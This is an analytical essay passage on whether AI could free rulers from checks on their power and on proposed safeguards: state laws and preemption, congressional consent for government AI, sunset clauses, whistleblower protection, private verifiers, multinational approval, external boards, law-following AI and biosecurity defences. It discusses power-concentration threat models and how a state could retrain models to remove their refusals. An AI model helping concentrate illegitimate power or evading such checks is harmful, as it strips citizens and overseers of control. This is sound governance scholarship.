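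Rost's argument concerns a single superintelligent AI with limited legal authority, not a government that uses AI. Extending it to an executive with much better AI than the courts and the legislature have seems reasonable. But the argument is weaker there, because the people in charge would still be human, and others could question them under oath and remove them from office. Rost acknowledges that several AI systems checking one another could change the analysis.

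### Whether AI could make rulers less secure

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that an authoritarian ruler who uses AI to predict dissent has to choose between missing real opponents and punishing innocent people. Suppose a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can ignore the alarms, which makes the system useless, or pursue them and anger thousands of people. Citizens also learn to avoid whatever triggers the system, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

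Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the health code that China used during the Covid pandemic to decide who could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that grievances about such arbitrary controls contributed to the nationwide protests that November. The government abruptly loosened the restrictions in December.

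Better AI would weaken part of this argument. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the same scan would produce about 100 false alarms, and AI agents could investigate each of them cheaply. In the Henan case, officials already knew whom they wanted to stop, so there was no prediction error. More importantly, false alarms threaten a ruler only if the people they anger can do something about it. A ruler who no longer needed public support could punish many innocent people without risking their hold on power.

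Rulers still need some people, as events in Iran showed. AI cameras there detected women without headscarves but did not stop them from defying the dress code or prevent the uprising of January 2026. The government survived by killing protesters, possibly more than 30,000, with help from foreign militias. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats with AI surveillance still rely on enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey. This doesn't contradict Amodei, who was writing about what more powerful AI might make possible. Lian's argument no longer applies if machines can replace the enforcers.

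Citizens and courts can also use AI. Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who study Chinese censorship, told Truex that AI does not inherently favour either side. Governments also learned to use social media for repression, although people had once expected it to spread democracy. Roberts described Eddie Yang's argument that censorship can undermine AI censors. People who censor themselves leave few examples of dissent for training the AI, so it may fail to recognise dissent in a crisis. Bullock and colleagues add that AI could help people hide their finances and communications from the state.

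How much this helps depends on which AI systems people can use. China can block ChatGPT and require domestic companies to censor their models. Pan asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, and it deleted the whole conversation once Mao Zedong came up.

Rival companies and states might keep AI systems comparable to the ruler's. Carvalho expects less danger if AGI is cheap enough for individuals to run on their own computers, because nobody could coerce them by cutting off access. But Carvalho thinks elites could stop needing workers even if many companies compete to sell AI. Foreign rivals may also do little for people at home, since another country's AI might deter an invasion without helping dissidents. A domestic company could refuse to help the ruler, provided the ruler could not take its models.

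In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) doubts that even authoritarian states would stay in control, arguing that autonomous AI will erode state power as governments come to rely on systems they cannot hold to account. If so, AI might not give a dictator lasting power, but ordinary citizens would have no more control over it than the dictator would.

### What the argument assumes about AI progress

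A ruler could become independent of the public only if AI did most of what soldiers, officials and workers do, including physical work that requires robots. A small group would have to control the best systems, and the systems would have to obey it. All this would have to happen before courts, legislatures and voters could adapt. Slower progress would give them time to acquire similar systems and change the law. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI had stopped improving in December 2025, power might still have become moderately concentrated, but within the range seen in the past.

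AI could weaken the checks on a state even if it replaced only some of the people a ruler relies on. A ruler who needs ten thousand loyal people instead of a million can pay each of them more and watch them more closely. But the ruler would still depend on those ten thousand, who could turn against the ruler together.

The argument is mostly theoretical. No government has replaced most of its soldiers, officials or taxpayers with AI, so nobody has observed what happens to citizens' rights afterwards. The research on facial recognition in China did measure an effect on unrest, but the local governments it studied still needed human police.

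## Proposed safeguards and whether they would hold

Four questions help to judge any safeguard against a state that misuses its power over AI. Who would notice that officials had broken a limit? Who could punish the state for it? Why would they act? Would the safeguard still work if the state had the strongest AI? The first three come from Weingast's idea of a self-enforcing limit, and the fourth from the altered game, in which citizens can no longer remove the ruler. Most of the proposals are American, and Congress had passed none of the federal bills by early December 2026.

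### State laws and federal preemption

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws built around transparency, which require developers to publish safety frameworks for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to officials. If the federal government loses interest in safety, or is lenient with a favoured company, these states can still enforce their own rules.

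This arrangement meets only some of Weingast's five conditions. The states share a common market and cannot print money. But they have no secure authority over AI, because Congress can override their laws through preemption. They also do not bear all their own losses. A state that relaxes its rules to attract a developer gains jobs and tax revenue, while the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic could live anywhere. Competition between states could therefore weaken safety rules, much as the regions in Cai and Treisman's model shield firms from central regulators. A large state can resist this pressure by applying its rules to every developer that does business there.

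The federal government can also discourage state laws without overriding them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws and tied federal money, including broadband grants, to how states regulate AI. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, call this "managed federalism", because states keep their authority but have reasons not to use it. A Utah bill on AI safety and transparency won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. An Arizona proposal to label misleading AI-generated media stalled after the order. These two cases are weak evidence that federal pressure stops state laws, since most bills fail anyway.

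The Supreme Court held in 2012 that the federal government may not in effect compel states by threatening to withhold funds they already receive. But Ko and Stroud note that only the affected states could challenge the order in court, and judges have little to rule on if a legislature quietly drops a bill.

Congress could settle the question by statute. A House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) praised the draft's federal rules but opposed passing it as written, because courts might read that phrase to cover far more than the three frontier laws. The two representatives who negotiated the draft introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill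 would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

Senate negotiators were also planning to override state laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November, would instead let states go further than the federal rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups had asked the Senate in a September letter to let states go beyond federal rules (ARI, 2026).

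There is a good case for some preemption. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) argue that model development is a national industry in which the federal government is building unusual expertise. They also describe a compromise from 1967, when Congress overrode state rules on car emissions but let California seek permission to keep stricter ones. Carmakers found that they could manage two standards. A similar exception for AI would preserve a second regulator alongside the federal government without having all fifty states set their own rules.

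However, state AI laws restrain developers, not the federal government. California can make a company publish its safety plans but cannot stop the Pentagon from misusing the company's model. State regulators are therefore a better safeguard against federal neglect than against federal abuse. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* also notes that most state attorneys general lack the technical staff to evaluate AI products, and proposes a federally funded network to help them. The network would be based at the Federal Trade Commission, so its independence would depend on how well the law protected it from the commission's leaders.

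### Consent from Congress

Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a safeguard aimed at the executive branch. Congress would list the government functions most open to abuse, such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence, prosecution and the use of troops at home, and ban AI from them by default. To use an AI system for one of these functions, the president would have to describe the system, its test results, its safeguards and who may operate it. Congress could then amend the plan and approve it as an ordinary law. Narrow AI systems, testing and development would be exempt.

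O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, identifies possible crimes, and recommends whom to prosecute. It would probably find thousands of real offences, but a government could also use it against opponents and ignore offences by its allies. A default ban would set a clear rule even where every source of data was lawful.

The ban would also change how many votes it takes to stop the president. Without it, Congress would usually need two thirds of both chambers to outlaw a use of AI that the president supports, because the president can veto the bill. With the ban, the president would need approval from both chambers, so a majority in either one could block the plan. It also helps that Congress would decide before the executive had the system. But a president whose party controls both chambers might get everything approved.

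Enforcement is the weaker part of the plan. Officials and suppliers who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, but the Justice Department answers to the president, who can also pardon federal crimes. Suppliers might still hesitate, since a later administration could seek civil penalties. Someone would also have to discover the breach. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that much of this work is secret, that legislatures often lack access to it, and that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data.

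O'Keefe would therefore give Congress its own AI research office, with secure computers and staff cleared to see classified plans. The majority and minority parties would each have their own experts, and the minority's experts would have a political reason to look for abuses. Congress created a similar technical office, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 but defunded it in 1995, and it could close a new one just as easily.

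The main drawback is delay. Congress passes few laws, and its deadlock could keep useful AI out of government for years, including during an unforeseen emergency. O'Keefe accepts the concern but thinks an automated executive without closer oversight would be disastrous. Limiting the ban to a few functions reduces the delay, since many agencies would never need Congress's approval.

### Sunset clauses and constitutional limits

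A sunset clause ends a power or an approval on a set date unless somebody renews it. O'Keefe would use such clauses for the riskiest government systems, so officials would have to return to Congress to keep those systems running.

The FRONTIER Act would put time limits on emergency orders against developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This broadly means a present or impending risk of an incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

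A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. A court might intervene sooner, at least with a temporary order, as one did 17 days after Anthropic sued the Pentagon. The strength of the safeguard also depends heavily on who decides whether to renew the order. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, because the person who benefits from the power also decides whether to extend it. Renewal by Congress is a stronger check, but a deadlocked Congress could let an order lapse while the danger remained.

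The FRONTIER Act would also limit powers that officials already have. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock described this as a de facto licensing regime with no due process. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. They could still act on other grounds, such as military supply.

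The Constitution limits licensing even if Congress writes no safeguards. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away something the company is entitled to. The First Amendment may require more. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected, and that any ban imposed before a court rules must be brief. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear that the amendment protects a trained model, which consists mostly of numbers that no person wrote.

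The FRONTIER Act resembles the *Freedman* rules in some ways. A developer could seek an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. But judges often defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case. They would also have to assess technical claims about a model, and if the executive had much better AI than the courts did, it could make weak evidence hard to challenge.

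### Whistleblowers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger from AI, even if their company has broken no law. An employee whose company retaliates would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court. Hostile officials could therefore delay a case, which would be hard on someone who has lost a job, but they could not keep it out of court by failing to decide it. Asterisk's article acknowledges that they could still rush out a poor decision before the deadline. That would at least put their position on record.

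The main federal proposals were weaker on whistleblowing. The June draft protected only people who report violations of federal law, which Bullock considers nearly useless because state laws already protect those people. The FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

Grassley's bill mainly helps employees tell the government about dangers inside companies. When the government is the wrongdoer, the witnesses are more likely to be soldiers, analysts and officials. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* argues that AI seems to weaken two restraints on national-security officials, namely leaks and tensions between agencies. If AI agents did most of the work, few people would be left to leak anything. Requiring human review of certain AI decisions would preserve some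 witnesses but lose some of the speed and savings that made AI attractive.

### Private verifiers

Dean Ball proposed in 2025 that the government license private organisations to check AI developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that passed would get protection from some lawsuits over harm done by their users. The government would supervise these organisations and could revoke the licence of a careless one, but would not approve each model itself.

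The FRONTIER Act would make such checks compulsory for the largest developers. A verifier could inspect unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. Only the Secretary could then stop the model. Because the verifier would find dangers and the Secretary would act on them, a Secretary who wanted to punish a company would find it harder to invent a danger that the company's verifier had not seen.

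Verifiers may be too friendly to the companies they check. Illinois requires audits but lets developers choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Federal conflict-of-interest rules, backed by the threat of losing a licence, could help. But that threat also gives the government leverage over verifiers. An official who could not legally order a company to change its model might hint to the company's verifier that its licence was at risk. The FRONTIER Act requires annual reports on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry, and similar reports on whether they are independent of the Commerce Department would be useful.

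Verifiers would do little to constrain the government's own use of AI. They would inspect developers, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so a government with the strongest models could use them without inspection by verifiers.

### Approval by several governments

Another way to divide power is to require several governments to approve the most dangerous training runs. No single government could then approve its own project or use a licence to favour a domestic company. Whether this divides power depends on the details. PauseAI, a campaign group, has proposed a global body that could decide which models anyone may train or deploy, over the objections of individual countries. The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays on AI and power, criticises this as a dramatic concentration of power, and PauseAI concedes that centralising AI might make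 a takeover more likely.

Separate vetoes avoid creating one powerful body but make deadlock more likely. Suppose five governments vote independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of blocking a safe project for selfish reasons. If all five must agree, a safe project has a 59 percent chance of approval. If four are enough, the chance rises to 92 percent. But if each government also has a 30 percent chance of approving a dangerous project, requiring four votes instead of five raises the chance of its approval from about 0.2 percent to 3 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and real governments might all make the same mistake under the same pressure.

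Governments would have good reasons to watch one another, because a rival's secret project could threaten them. They could inspect data centres and punish a country that cheated by withholding chips or trade. The threat of punishment would weaken if one country got far enough ahead. Foreign governments also have less reason to care how a state treats its own citizens. Approving a training run gives them no control over what a government does with the finished model.

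### Andy Hall's test for constitutions

Andy Hall, a political economist, is one of the few writers on AI who draw directly on Weingast's work. His *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, 2026) uses Douglass North and Weingast's history of English government debt. Before 1688 the Crown often changed or broke the terms of its loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. After the Glorious Revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change taxes or loan terms, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a monarch who cheated. Both sides gained by keeping to the settlement, because Parliament had agreed to fund the state.

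Hall applies this to the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. Hall admires the document but says it is not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. Hall compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king whose tolerant policies rested on his own values and did not bind his successors.

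As a first step, Hall proposes an external board of five to seven members with a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days for independent review, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. Such a board could notice a problem and penalize the company for it, if the company did not control who sat on the board. But a company that accepts a 90-day delay may lose its lead. Hall suggests that companies could agree to outside review if their rivals do the same.

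*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* describes a weaker review body for Google, in which Google's cloud division holds two of the seven seats and delays are capped at ten days. Google would find this easier to accept, but ten days is not long to examine a complicated contract.

Hall's test is aimed at companies and only partly fits regulators. An agency fails it if it can rewrite its own rules whenever they become inconvenient, and the unpublished White House testing framework seems to fail for this reason. A regulator that works under a statute does better, because it cannot amend the law and a court can overrule it. But while a company can bind itself with a contract that the state enforces, limits on the state depend on courts, legislators and voters having different interests from the executive and enough power to act on them.

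### Models that refuse illegitimate orders

AI systems trained to refuse illegal orders could partly replace the soldiers and officials who refuse them now. O'Keefe has argued that government AI systems should work this way, and he calls such systems "law-following AI". This safeguard would take effect at the moment of the abuse, before any court could rule. It could also become more useful as the state's AI grew stronger, if the strongest models refused illegal orders.

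Unlike a soldier, though, a model is not independent of a state that can retrain it. A government that owns the model can remove its refusals, and one that rents it can pressure the developer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. O'Keefe's two proposals could reinforce each other. Congress could approve one version of a model and prohibit changes to its refusals. Its own technical staff could then check that officials were still using that version, but only if the executive gave them access.

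O'Keefe also warns that the law always has gaps and that capable AI will be good at finding them. A law-following model might analyse purchased data about a president's critics, which can be legal. A broader instruction to refuse "illegitimate" orders would cover more abuses, but somebody has to decide what is illegitimate. Two courts disagreed on whether the Pentagon had broken the law in Anthropic's case, and a model might refuse a lawful order during a battle. Strict obedience to law is also dangerous in other ways. Scholars at a 2025 workshop hosted by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) discussed "perfect enforcement", in which AI could apply every law without the discretion that people now use.

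### Technical defences

The Intelligence Curse proposes to reduce the need for central power. If AI could not easily help someone start a pandemic or shut down a power grid, governments would have less reason to control who may build it. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, and cities would test wastewater for new pathogens. Ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would kill germs in the air. AI could rewrite old software to remove security flaws. Several of these measures together might stop most attacks, though no single one would stop them all.

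These defences depend much less on good officials than a licensing system does. An ultraviolet lamp works whoever is president, and nobody can use it to punish a newspaper. Some measures, such as compulsory checks on people who buy synthetic DNA, do need state power, but that power is narrower than one over all advanced AI. The defences take money and time to build, and a dangerous model might arrive before they are ready.

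There may be less time than the essays assumed. They estimated that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability. METR, the research group whose measurements they used, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50 percent reliability was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Better defences against criminals would also do little to restrain a state that uses AI against its own citizens. The Intelligence Curse recommends spreading AI widely and building tools that keep human workers productive, so that governments continue to need them. This addresses the cause of the problem in the altered game, but it may stop working once AI can do nearly everything people do. Spreading powerful AI also gives more people the means to cause a disaster, so those defences would have to come first.
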